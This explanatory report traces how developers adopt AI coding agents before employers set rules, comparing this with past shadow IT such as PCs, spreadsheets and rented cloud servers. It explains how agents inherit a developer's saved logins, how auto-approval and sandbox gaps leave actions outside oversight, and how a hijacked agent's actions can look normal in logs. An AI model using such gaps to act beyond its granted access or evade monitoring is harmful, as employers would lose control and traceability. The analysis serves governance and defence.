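# Autonomous coding agents adopted by developers before their organizations have rules for them

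## How organizations approve software and what a coding agent can do

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to edit files, run commands and complete a programming task. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor. Coding agents became a recognizable kind of product in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted one by February 2026. Developers often start using an agent at work before their employer has bought it, reviewed its security or written rules for it.

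Bottom-up adoption, in which workers or teams start using a tool before their organization makes any decision about it, is much older than AI. Employees brought personal computers and spreadsheets into offices that already had a computing department. Later they rented cloud servers with credit cards and built products on free code packages that nobody had reviewed. Shadow IT is the usual name for hardware, software or online services that people use for work without the IT department's knowledge or approval. When the unapproved tool is an AI system, it is called shadow AI.

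In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that employees were taking up new AI services faster than organizations could assess them and offer approved alternatives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The agency relied partly on research by Microsoft, which sells approved alternatives. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports that the research found 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. That figure covers all kinds of staff and mostly reflects chatbot use.

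### The approval route

Most large organizations put new software through roughly the same approval stages. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, publishes its own procedure in unusual detail, with a target time for each stage. The table is based on the procurement pages of GitLab's handbook.

| Stage | What it should catch | GitLab's target |
|---|---|---|
| Request and buyer's check | Missing contract papers, or a price that differs from the contract | 2 days |
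| Budget review | Spending that nobody has budgeted for | 2 days |
| IT review | Software that duplicates an existing tool or that IT cannot support | 2 days |
| Legal review | Unreasonable obligations, unclear ownership, missing data agreements | 3–21 days |
| Price negotiation, for online software above $25,000 | Overpayment | 12 days |
| Security review | A supplier that could leak, corrupt or lose company data | 4–14 days |
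| Privacy review | Personal data going to a supplier without proper terms | 4–14 days |
| Final check, approvals and signature | A commitment that nobody with authority has made | 6 days |

Several of the reviews run in parallel, so GitLab expects a request to take from five days to a little over three weeks. The wait can be longer because the time for the security review is counted only from when the supplier returns a questionnaire, which often takes one or two weeks, and contract talks with a new supplier can last months. Public bodies are no faster. *GCC/OIT*, a software request schedule from Maricopa Community Colleges in Arizona, allows three to four weeks for legal review alone.

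The security review is the most relevant part of software approval here. Under GitLab's *Security Third Party Risk Management*, reviewers first rate a purchase by the sensitivity of the data involved, using colors from green to red. An online service that will handle orange or red data needs an independent security audit and evidence of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. It must also support single sign-on, so that employees log in with their company account and the company can close that account in one place. An assessment is valid for 12 months. GitLab won't approve a supplier before assessing it, but a manager can accept a known deficiency if the business needs the tool.

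After buying software, an organization sets up accounts and monitoring. GitLab puts management software on its Mac laptops and reserves the right to monitor company equipment. According to GitLab's *Claude*, every employee gets an account for the approved AI tool through single sign-on, and nobody creates their own access tokens (strings that work as passwords for programs). Staff may use the tool with data up to the orange level. GitLab therefore knows who has an account and which tokens exist, which it would not know if employees had signed up privately.

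Nearly all of this depends on someone filing a request. GitLab employees cannot avoid the request by buying software and claiming the expense, because under *Individual Use Software*, the company does not reimburse software charged to a personal or corporate card. They must first get approval from a manager and from the security and privacy teams, which "may take several weeks". However, GitLab's acceptable use policy generally permits free programs for individual use, with exceptions such as unauthorized browser extensions, and the company can later remove any that prove unsafe. The rules on sensitive data still cover free tools, but without a purchase request, the developer has to apply them.

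An organization can also restrict what people install on its devices. NIST, the US standards agency, has a security control for user-installed software, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces in *NIST 800-53 CM-11*. Under this control, an organization defines which installations it permits, such as those from an approved app store, and enforces the policy by procedure or automatically. Such restrictions work better for an accounts department than for programmers, who install and run unfamiliar code as part of the job.

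The NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance, published in July 2023, lists slow or ineffective request processes among the causes of shadow IT. It advises against unnecessary lockdowns because staff who cannot get a tool officially will find their own. It also says that shadow IT is rarely malicious, and that an unapproved tool may pose no risk or a critical one, but "The organisation simply doesn't know."

### The agent loop

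A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives the model a set of tools, runs the tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small job through OpenAI's harness, and the steps are much the same in other products.

1. **Task.** The developer asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project to its readers.
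2. **Model output.** The harness sends the model this request together with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool.
3. **Tool call.** In Bolin's example the output names the shell, a tool that runs commands on the developer's computer, and gives a command that prints the current README.
4. **Optional permission.** The harness may now show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve the action before the harness carries it out. Under auto-approval the harness carries out some or all actions without asking.
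5. **Result.** The harness runs the command and adds the text of the README to the conversation.
6. **Repeat.** The model receives the longer conversation and produces its next output, perhaps an edit to the file. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call, only a message that the diagram is in place.

Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A developer who wants to approve each one has to stay at the screen, but much of an agent's appeal is that it works in the background. Products differ in how much approval they require by default, and these defaults change. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks risky ones, and the user sees few prompts.

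The permission prompt is a feature of the harness, and by default the developer configures the harness. An employer that has never heard of the tool therefore has no say in step 4.

### What an agent can reach

When a developer starts an agent in a terminal, the harness normally runs under that developer's user account. The operating system applies the account's permissions whether a person typed a command or a model generated it. Anthropic describes the agent's access to the terminal as "Any command you could run". If the developer has a saved login for the company's cloud provider that permits deleting a production database, the agent can delete the database too. The agent needs no password of its own, and nobody in the company has to grant it access.

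Some of the damage a coding agent does can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. But Anthropic warns that these copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, the actions an employer would worry about most.

An agent can have at most the access of the developer who runs it, and several measures can reduce that access. A sandbox, for instance, confines a program to certain folders and network connections, but it may not cover every tool. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox covers the built-in shell tool but not tools that the user connects from outside, which have to enforce their own limits. Running the agent on a separate machine, with a copy of one project and no saved logins, is more thorough. The same model with the same instructions can do far less there than on a senior engineer's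 laptop. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK make this their main point in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access.

Borrowed credentials also make it harder to tell from the logs who acted. The agencies describe a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has wide access to payments and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and approves payments through it. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the logs look normal and the company detects the attack late. A coding agent on a laptop raises the same difficulty even without an attacker, since a server that records only account names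 will show the developer's name whether the developer or the agent ran a command. Code repositories make the distinction somewhat easier. Robbes and colleagues could count agents because many of them add a co-author line to the changes they make, but users can switch that line off.

Earlier AI tools for programmers could do less than coding agents. A chatbot without tools returns text, which, in the words of Anthropic's glossary, "you must apply yourself". If it suggests a command that would erase a folder, nothing is erased until somebody runs the command in a terminal. The main risk to the employer comes from what staff paste into the chat. Code completion proposes the next line or block in the editor, and the developer accepts or rejects it. It sends surrounding code to the provider, the company that supplies the model, but it does not run the program or log in to a server. An agent also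 sends code to the provider, but it can run programs and log in to servers too.

In a standard security review, an audit certificate and a penetration test provide evidence about the supplier's own systems, but little evidence about what a program will do on a laptop with access to its saved logins. GitLab applies a lighter review to software for individual use because it considers such software less risky. That is reasonable for a drawing program, but a coding agent for a single developer could fall into the same category unless a separate rule covered it. GitLab does have a separate risk framework for AI tools.

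### Control after adoption

Governance lag is the time between the first real use of a tool in an organization and the first rules that effectively limit that use. A policy that nobody follows does not end the lag. Rules take effect at control points, where someone can see, limit or stop what a tool does. For software, the usual control points are the account, the device, the package registry from which developers download code, and the merge, when a change enters a project's shared code.

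It helps to split control into four abilities, because different people often hold them.

- **To see** is to know that the tool is in use and what it does. A network team may notice traffic to a provider without knowing which project the traffic concerns.
- **To decide** is to have the authority to permit or refuse the tool. A security department may have that authority and no idea that there is anything to decide.
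- **To limit** is to narrow what the tool can do while people go on using it, through a sandbox, a weaker account or a rule about data. Anthropic lets IT departments enforce settings that developers cannot override, but a department has to know about the tool before it can use them.
- **To stop** is to end an action or the use of the tool altogether. The developer can interrupt a running agent with a key, if the developer is watching. The provider can close an account but may not know whose employee is behind it.

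Official advice includes most of these measures together. In August 2026 the NCSC recommended logs, actions that investigators can trace to a particular system or user, sandboxes and an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In May it had said that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organization cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Both pieces of advice assume that the organization is still choosing whether to deploy an agent, but under bottom-up adoption its developers have already done so.

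### What a slow review costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the length of the lag matters more than it may seem to. If 3% of a firm's 1,000 developers use an unapproved agent when the security review begins, and that share rises steadily by 3 percentage points a month, the firm has 30 + 30*t* users after *t* months. A developer-month is one developer using the agent for one month. Because growth is steady, the total number of developer-months is the average number of users multiplied by the length of the review in months.

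After nine months the firm has 300 users:

(30 + 300) ÷ 2 × 9 = 1,485 developer-months

With a review half as long, it has 165 users at the end:

(30 + 165) ÷ 2 × 4.5 = 438.75, or about 439 developer-months

Halving the review removes about 70% of the unapproved use, because it cuts the months with the most users. Delay before the review has the same effect as delay during it. If nobody notices the agent for four and a half months and the review then takes another four and a half, the total is again 1,485. Nine months is long by GitLab's targets, so in a firm with similar procedures, much of the lag would probably come before anyone files a request.

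The sum gives every developer-month equal weight, although the risk varies. One developer whose agent can change production systems may expose the firm to more risk than a hundred whose agents can see only a test project. The sum also excludes any use after the day of approval, but approval changes little beyond the tool's official status if developers keep the same settings and saved logins. A refusal may change even less if developers keep using the tool through private accounts.

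Few real organizations have monthly counts of this kind, so their histories have to cover simpler questions: who adopted the technology, what let them skip approval, how the organization found out, who could stop it, and which controls lasted.

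## Personal computers, spreadsheets and online software bought outside the IT department

In the 1970s, an office worker who wanted something from a company computer normally had to ask the data processing department, the forerunner of today's IT department. Its staff ran the machines, wrote the programs and kept a queue of requests. Personal computers let other departments avoid the queue. VisiCalc, the first popular PC spreadsheet, went on sale in 1979 and the IBM PC in 1981, and a manager could often pay for both from an ordinary office budget. *What Is an "End-User"?* (Martin, 1990) linked the spread of PCs to falling prices and to frustration with slow, inflexible IT departments. The computing trade called the new users "end users", a term Martin found "rather ugly" because it reflected the IT department's view of everyone outside it.

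### End users in seven companies

John Rockart and Lauren Flannery of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began an early study of end-user computing in 1980. They interviewed staff at seven companies where employees already did a lot of their own computing, so the results describe early adopters rather than typical firms. Their main article, *The management of end user computing*, published in 1983, divided users into six types.

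Martin describes the six types. The first two wrote no programs. One used software that others had made, and the other used commands to control its output. The third type wrote programs for their own use. The fourth, "functional support personnel", were accountants, planners and similar staff who had become their department's unofficial programmers. The last two were professionals, one group helping non-programmers with their software and the other writing programs for them.

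An earlier paper with the same title, *The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981), shows how the unofficial programmers came about. Rockart and Flannery reported about 30 interviews at the first company they had finished studying, a large maker of information processing products that they called APEX. Its employees did this work at terminals connected to the company's central computers (time-sharing), not yet on PCs, and mostly used the programming language APL. In under a decade, this activity had grown from nothing to more than 3,000 users and a quarter of the data processing operating budget. Management had assumed that departmental budgets would limit it, but departments all over the company overspent.

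Everyone interviewed said a major reason was that the official programmers were slow. One APL programmer said that a user would wait at least eight months before the traditional group started work, and perhaps years more for the finished system. APEX also limited how many programmers the official groups could employ, but other departments could hire or train their own. Many of these people were in effect full-time programmers, but the organization chart listed them as "financial analysts" or "market researchers", so nobody had to approve a new software team.

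The company came to depend on what the users built. One employee maintained a model that turned the annual plan into sales targets for each region. Regional analysts broke the targets down further with their own programs, and the results fed the system that determined salespeople's bonuses. The model had no adequate documentation. APEX had documentation standards for APL programs, but they applied only to systems "critical to the business". The users decided which systems were critical, and they seldom included their own.

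Rockart and Flannery feared that companies would let end-user computing grow unmanaged and then suppress it. They had seen this happen with data processing, when top managers alarmed by the cost cut worthwhile projects along with bad ones. In 1981 they advised companies to set policies, organize support and decide on controls before it happened again. In their 1983 article they added that each of the six types of end user needed different education, support and control. They also urged IT managers to create a new computing environment for end users and to involve the functional support people in running it.

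APEX was only partly a case of shadow IT. The IT department ran the central computers, so it could measure total use and charge for it, even if it knew little about the programs. It had no such way to measure the use of a PC on another department's desk. Employees did not always have to bypass the IT department, however. In 1974, according to EDP Analyzer (1981), IBM Canada's IT department began encouraging employees to write some of their own programs, partly because maintaining existing systems took up 70% of its time.

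In most places, end-user computing began before there were rules for it. For *A Field Study of End User Computing*, Benson (1983) interviewed 67 end users and 19 IT professionals at twenty locations in St. Louis between December 1982 and March 1983. End-user computing was already growing fast, and the IT departments were still trying to write policies for it.

### Why people go around the IT department

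By the 2000s, unapproved tools were often online services. A department could subscribe to one and use it in a browser, without installing a server or justifying a large purchase. Developers could rent cloud servers with similar ease.

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic works published from 2000 to August 2018. It separates shadow IT from "business-managed IT", which a business department runs openly. The table lists the main causes the review found for both, with the share of works that discussed each one.

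| Cause | Share of works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Official systems do the job badly | 41% | A central system that is rigid or holds wrong data |
| The IT department and the business do not understand each other | 41% | Extensive paperwork for a small pilot project |
| Workers expect to perform better, or copy their colleagues | 30% | An employee who accepts a risk to get results |
| The IT department is slow | 21% | A long purchasing process |
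| Technology is easier to obtain and use | 21% | Web services and smartphones |
| The tool looks cheaper | 19% | Rent with a low initial cost |
| Rules are missing or weak | 12% | No policy that covers shadow IT |
| Workers do not know the rules | 8% | A breach that the employee is unaware of |

These shares measure how much attention researchers gave each cause, which may differ from how much shadow IT that cause produces. Case and interview studies were the most common kind in the review, and people who have gone around the IT department have a reason to blame it. One reviewed study, by Haag and co-authors, also casts doubt on poor official systems as an explanation. People who used unapproved systems rated the mandatory one no less useful than other people did. The researchers concluded that improving the official system would probably not keep users away from the alternatives.

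Weak enforcement may matter more than its low place in the table suggests. Four of the nine organizations in a study by Silic and Back had no policy covering shadow IT. Where standards existed, Dittes and co-authors found that 80% of the employees who broke them did not know it. Training may not stop this, since Klotz and colleagues warn that people who understand the risks better may carry on anyway.

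### Innovation and risk

The case for shadow IT is that the people who do a job often know best what tool it needs. In one company in the review, employees built a web platform to help sales representatives and engineers manage orders, with construction drawings, order schedules and calculations. A central IT department with a long queue might never have reached such a specialized request. Klotz and colleagues also cite evidence that people perform better with software they developed themselves. But people also rate such software more highly, so their praise is a poor guide to its quality. Researchers found the expected economic benefits in only a few cases, such as a reduction in transport costs.

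One objection to systems bought outside the IT department is that the department cannot assess a system it doesn't know about, or plan for its failure. Often only one or two employees understand the system, and when they leave nobody can maintain it. Separate systems also produce conflicting copies of the same data. In one interview study, all ten IT managers raised security as a threat, compared with four of the ten business managers. The business managers may be complacent, or the IT managers may be protecting their authority; the interviews don't show which.

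Both cases can apply to the same system. The sales-target model at APEX was useful enough for the whole sales force to depend on it, which made its lack of documentation dangerous. The benefit usually comes early and goes to the department that built the system. Many of the problems come later, and some fall on other people, such as the IT staff who have to connect it to other systems.

Much of the danger comes from secrecy, which a company can end while keeping the tool. Klotz and colleagues therefore favor permitting such systems under controls and banning them outright only for critical processes and in highly regulated businesses. But openness is not enough if the company then reviews the tool poorly, as JPMorgan Chase found.

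### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can pay their debts. An appendix to the bank's own account of the losses, published in January 2013, covers a new model that the office used to calculate value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days.

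An analyst in London developed the model, which ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next, according to passages quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The bank later found a mistake in a formula that was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead, which halved every result. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is 1 point and the average is 2.5, so the correct answer is 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5, gives 20%. The bank concluded in its report that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk, which made the portfolio look safer than it was.

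JPMorgan had an approval process for such models, but it was weak. The bank's Model Review Group was responsible for checking them, and the manual spreadsheets came to light during its review. On January 23, 2012, the trader who supervised the analyst told him in an email to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation. The bank reported some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result. The group approved the model with the manual process still in place.

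The model was business-managed IT, not shadow IT, since the reviewers knew who had built it and how it worked, and had the authority to reject it. An ordinary software purchase review would not have helped, because the office already had Excel and the danger came from what an employee built with it.

Traders chose the positions that lost the money, so the formula was not the only cause. How much the weak controls contributed is disputed. Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review inside job* (2013) quoted a critic who distrusted the bank's account because JPMorgan employees had directed the review. He thought it should have established how the risk models meant to protect the bank "got dismantled". A committee of the board agreed with the substance of management's report after its own interviews and document review, but this review was also internal to the bank.

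Afterwards the bank replaced the office's senior managers and recovered pay from those most directly involved. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the bank improved its governance of models, and the board approved more systematic reports on model approval to its risk committee. It also decided to add people with risk expertise to internal audit.

### Counting online services

Firms cannot easily count services they don't know about, and most published counts come from companies that sell ways to find them. In 2015, Cisco compared IT departments' estimates of how many cloud services their companies used with usage data from its customers' networks. The estimates averaged 51, while the data showed 730.

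Cisco sold a service for discovering and managing cloud use, so a large gap was good for its business. The method was still better than asking employees what they used, because network data also picks up services that people have forgotten or don't want to mention. But the difference between 730 and 51 is a poor measure of danger, because a count gives a website that one employee tried once the same weight as a service that holds the customer database. An IT chief who underestimates the total may also still know about the most important services.

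Surveys of people give conflicting figures. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding that 80% of employees use software their IT department has not approved. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post-Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a later review of 67 studies, puts adoption at 30–40% before the COVID-19 pandemic and 41% in 2022, with a projected rise to 75% by 2027. The 2022 figure is barely above the pre-pandemic range, and the 80% finding already exceeds the projection for 2027. The figures probably rest on different definitions of unapproved use, so they do not form a trend.

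### What firms did about it

Many firms first responded by offering help. The Butler Cox Foundation (1982), a British research group for IT managers, published guidelines for setting up a support service for end users. The guidelines included advice on marketing the service to staff, presumably because staff didn't have to use it. A support center addressed the complaint that IT departments were slow, and it gave those departments a chance to learn what people were building.

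Others tightened control. *Successful Implementation of End-User Computing*, a study of ten large firms, found that firms commonly did this when top managers questioned the cost, and that it could make users less satisfied. Some firms went further and took the work back. One company described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Whose Responsibility is IT Management?* had spread system development across its business departments, but returned it to central IT because quality was poor and development had slowed.

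By the early 1990s, end-user computing was blending into ordinary corporate IT, according to senior IT executives at consumer-goods manufacturers surveyed for *The Convergence of Organizational and End-User Computing* (McLean and Kappelman, 1992). The executives considered the change largely successful, although they were partly judging their own work.

Online software brought the problem back, because departments could again adopt tools without asking anyone. Companies drew up lists of approved services and monitored network traffic for others. Approved lists are still used, as in NIST's control for user-installed software, but they don't show what people use instead. Network monitoring shows some of this, but employees may bypass it, as Klotz and colleagues note, and it can't detect a service that someone uses at home on a private phone. Firms can also look for unapproved tools through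 help-desk requests, staff surveys and scans of work computers. Offering support may work too, since employees who expect help have a reason to disclose what they use.

Organizations sometimes keep shadow systems after discovering them. *Leaving the Shadow*, a study based on 35 interviews, followed what happened to 27 shadow systems once their organizations had identified them. The organizations phased out some systems, replaced others, handed some to the IT department and left the rest with the business departments that had been running them. The systems in the last two groups survived, but someone was now recognized as responsible for them.

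Controls have lasted longer when they were tied to something users need from the company. Employees could use a standalone PC without the IT department, but they needed the department to connect it to company data or the company network, and the department could set conditions for the connection. *From PC's to Managerial Workstations* (1986), a survey of 25 of the largest PC users in finance, proposed that differences in how firms used and managed their PCs depended on how they had connected them. Companies now control online software in a similar way through the company account, as with GitLab's single sign-on. This control does not cover a service that an employee joined with a private email address.

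Spreadsheets are harder to control in this way. Anyone with Excel and a copy of the data can build a model that others come to rely on, without needing a new account or program. The people who rely on the result then have to check it themselves and be willing to delay using it.

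## Cloud servers rented with a credit card

Before 2006, a developer who needed a server at work usually had to wait for the company to approve the purchase, order the machine and install it, which could take weeks. In August 2006 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computing business, opened a test version of a service that rented out servers by the hour. According to *Amazon EC2 Beta*, Jeff Barr's launch post for AWS, a server cost 10 cents an hour and each account could run up to 20. Customers bought no hardware in advance, and a new server was ready within minutes.

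At that price, one server running for a 30-day month cost $72, plus storage and data transfer. Barr quoted a user who planned to analyze brain scans on 15 to 20 machines for a couple of hours every few weeks. Running 20 machines for two hours cost $4. Buying 20 machines would have required a capital request, but a manager was unlikely to question a $4 charge on a personal or team card.

Barr imagined the customer as a developer in a dorm room or spare bedroom, but the service also suited employees avoiding the purchasing department. Parasuraman later wrote in *Unshadow IT*, an article on AWS's own site, that the cloud may have "added fuel" to shadow IT. New Zealand's government notes in *Why people use shadow cloud*, on Digital.govt.nz, that some cloud services are free at a basic level or for a trial period. In those cases, the employer has no card payment to notice.

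A paid server at least left a trace in the form of a monthly charge, though the charge was easy to miss among other expenses. The consultancy OpenCredo (2015) warned that IT departments could not account for this spending and might keep buying equipment for teams that had already moved elsewhere.

### Were developers the real buyers?

The best-known argument about this change is in *The New Kingmakers*, a short 2013 book by Stephen O'Grady, co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk. O'Grady argued that developers in the 20th century depended on their employers because they could not afford the tools they needed. Free software removed much of that cost, and cheap rented servers removed much of the rest. Chiefmartec's *The New Kingmakers are a rising force in marketing too* (2013) repeats the book's example that $10 could rent a cluster of ten machines for eight hours. O'Grady also credited small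 early investments in start-ups, as well as the internet, which let developers learn from each other and reach users directly. He concluded that developers increasingly chose a company's technology, and that the chief information officer (CIO) might be the last to find out.

Churbuck's *The New Kingmakers — book review* (2014) quotes a story O'Grady used as evidence, about salespeople for MySQL, a free database. When a company told them they were wasting their time because it did not use MySQL, they would reply that its staff had downloaded the program 5,000 times in the past two years. The story shows that managers could be badly informed about what their developers were doing. However, downloads don't measure purchases, and one developer or automatic process can download the same program many times. O'Grady also said that the new balance of power did not yet apply to every technology sector.

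In other accounts, IT departments played a larger part in adopting the cloud. Everest Group, a consultancy, described CIOs who encouraged business departments to buy cloud services themselves, because IT staff had time only for critical systems, such as claims processing at an insurer. The departments could use the cloud for projects that IT had no time for. One unnamed CIO was happy for business users to do this if they asked suppliers the right questions and stayed away from critical applications. OpenCredo wrote that in some companies developers and IT operations adopted the cloud together, while shadow IT grew in companies where operations teams moved slowly.

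In 2017, AWS released a tool for managing many accounts. AWSInsider's *Better Handle for Multiple AWS Accounts Now Available* (2017) quotes Barr as saying that some customers had adopted AWS gradually, through decisions by separate teams, while others had acquired accounts by buying companies.

None of these sources counted how often each kind of adoption happened, and most had a commercial interest. RedMonk specializes in developers, consultancies advise IT departments, and AWS sells the servers. O'Grady's argument seems most convincing for small projects and first use. Developers could choose a service without asking, but they could not pay for a large system on a team card indefinitely. Management decided whether to move a whole bank or government department to the cloud, as the federal and Capital One cases below show.

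### Control through the bill and the account

If only the employee had the login for a rented server, the company could not turn it off itself. It had few options beyond canceling a corporate card or ordering the employee to shut the server down.

Control came back over more than a decade. AWS built the tools, and customers had to set them up.

In February 2010, AWS introduced combined billing, which let a company name one account to pay for all the others. AWS (2010) promised a combined view of costs and a detailed report for each account. There was also an incentive to join, because pooled usage could bring the company to a cheaper price tier sooner. According to the storage company NetApp, the owner of an existing account had to accept an emailed request before its charges moved to the shared bill. An account that nobody had told the company about stayed off that bill. Combined billing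 let the finance department see spending, but it did not limit what anybody did with a server.

In October 2012, AWS customers could choose a spending threshold and receive an email when charges passed it. They had to set up the alert and then confirm the email address (AWS, 2012). Users of the paying account could see every linked account's charges, while users of a linked account could see only that account's charges. After an alert, someone still had to log in and turn the server off.

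From February 2017, AWS Organizations let a company group its accounts and apply policies to all of them. Before that, according to AWSInsider, companies managed accounts one by one with their own scripts and manual procedures. The new policies overrode any permissions granted within a member account. If the company forbade deleting backups, even the account's administrator could not delete them. The service was free, but a company had to create the organization, add its accounts and write the policies.

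From December 2017, companies could connect their staff directory to AWS Single Sign-On, which let employees reach several AWS accounts through their company login. Companies still had to deal with separate passwords and access tokens that employees had created earlier.

AWS Service Catalog, released in 2015, let IT departments publish approved configurations that teams could start themselves. AWS Control Tower, released in 2019, created new accounts with logging and basic rules already in place. If one of the approved setups met a team's needs, the team could use it without waiting for approval or bypassing the process.

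Policies that could limit every account at once arrived more than ten years after the first rented server. Until then, companies had to build such controls themselves. Individual companies may have had effective rules much earlier, so this gap does not measure their governance lag.

These tools worked partly because developers benefited from joining, since the company paid the bill and an approved setup saved them work. Parasuraman therefore advised IT departments to make approved services quick to get and to offer secure sandboxes for unapproved products. AWS profits when companies use more of its services, so it has a financial interest in advising them to welcome experiments.

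### FedRAMP, the government's approval route

The White House led the US government's move to the cloud. In 2010 its Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began requiring agencies to use cloud services where feasible. In 2011 OMB established the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to check that those services were secure. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program.

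FedRAMP was meant to spare agencies from repeating each other's security reviews. On its most accessible route, a provider first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. The provider then hired an outside assessor, who tested the service and wrote a report. The sponsoring agency reviewed the results, had the provider fix problems and decided whether to accept the remaining risk. After a final check by the FedRAMP office, other agencies could reuse the work when making their own decisions.

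*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, gives eight providers' estimates of what the process cost, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates covered different things, and some included rebuilding a commercial product to meet federal rules. Four providers had trouble finding a sponsor because agencies that wanted a service did not want the cost of sponsoring it. The program had authorized 300 services by April 2023, almost 11 years after it began operating.

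Agencies also used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized. In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP, although OMB required it. One agency used 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Nine agencies, including GSA, still reported unauthorized services in the first quarter of fiscal 2023. Some of these services were older than FedRAMP and others met special needs, so developers paying by credit card do not explain all of them.

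OMB made the program mandatory in December 2011 but did not effectively monitor whether agencies complied. In 2019, the GAO recommended that OMB start doing so. The GAO closed the recommendation only in fiscal 2025, after OMB had begun to collect data on which cloud services agencies used and whether those services were authorized.

Approval has since become much faster, falling from an average of more than a year in July 2024, when OMB ordered a reform, to about five weeks by August 2025, according to GSA (2025). The agency did not say when the five weeks in its own figure began, so the figure may leave out months of preparation by the provider. The increase in volume is easier to check. FedRAMP counts 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, nearly half the total it had reached by April 2023.

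The reform also includes a new route, FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025. Providers need no agency sponsor, and they show that they meet measurable security indicators instead of writing long descriptions of their controls, as they did before. The first pilot drew 26 submissions, of which FedRAMP initially approved 12. The route opened to all providers in the summer of 2026, and FedRAMP issued the first entry-level certification under the final rules about 17 months after the announcement. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that by early November the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full certification at Class C, the level closest to the old "moderate" one. Nearly 100 other products were in process.

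The government can review products faster and still not know which ones its staff use. According to Will, FedRAMP said that agencies already used the pilot-approved products widely but that it lacked the data to show this properly.

Speed also doesn't help if the review is weak. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that in late 2024, government reviewers lacked confidence in assessing the overall security of a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive data, but FedRAMP authorized it anyway. The article also points to a possible conflict of interest, since the outside assessors work for and are paid by the companies they assess.

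### Capital One's approved cloud

Capital One, a large US bank, moved to the cloud openly and with management's support. It was among the first financial institutions to advertise the move, according to Bloomberg Law's *Capital One to Pay $80 Million Penalty Over Hack in OCC Accord*. In July 2019 the bank announced that a hacker had taken customer data from the Amazon servers it rented. The theft affected about 106 million people, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). The risk-data association ORX recorded about 100 million of them in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

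In its *Consent Order* (2020), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that in about 2015 Capital One had failed to establish effective ways of assessing the risks before it moved its systems. The bank also lacked adequate controls on its network and against data loss, and did not deal effectively with security alerts. Internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and the board failed to take effective action to hold management accountable for some of the concerns the auditors did raise.

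Capital One paid a civil penalty of $80 million, or about 75 cents for each person affected, without admitting or denying the findings. In a separate announcement, the OCC (2020) also blamed the bank for not correcting the problems in time, but credited it with notifying customers and repairing the damage. The regulator later released the bank from its extra oversight, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

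The bank's management knew about the cloud use and had the authority to limit or stop it, so better detection of shadow IT would have made no difference. Approving a cloud provider addresses only part of the risk. According to the GAO's account of federal cloud services, when a customer rents basic servers, the provider runs the hardware and the customer supplies the operating system and applications. The customer has to configure its own part safely and keep checking it. The OCC's findings concern this ongoing work as much as the original decision to move to the cloud.

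### What an agent on a laptop lacks

Companies could regain control of rented cloud servers because the servers stayed on the provider's premises and in its records. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop has only some of these features.

| Feature that helped | Rented server | Agent on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A bill | Repeats and grows with use | May be a small personal subscription, or nothing if the model also runs on the laptop |
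| An account | The company can bring it under central control | The company can manage it only if the developer uses a company account |
| An outside checkpoint | The provider checks each request to create, change or delete a server | Nobody outside the laptop has to approve a local command |
| A separate starting point | A new account contains no company data until someone adds it | The agent can start with the developer's files and saved logins |

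The most serious difference is that a local agent's commands don't pass through a checkpoint where a company can enforce its policy, although employers can impose settings on some harnesses. AWS could enforce a company's policy because a request to delete a server had to go through AWS, and a developer working from a laptop could not remove the policy.

A developer who opened a private cloud account in 2006 could experiment for weeks before putting anything important in it, so the company had some chance of noticing the bill before then. A coding agent can reach production systems in its first hour if the developer's saved logins give access to them.

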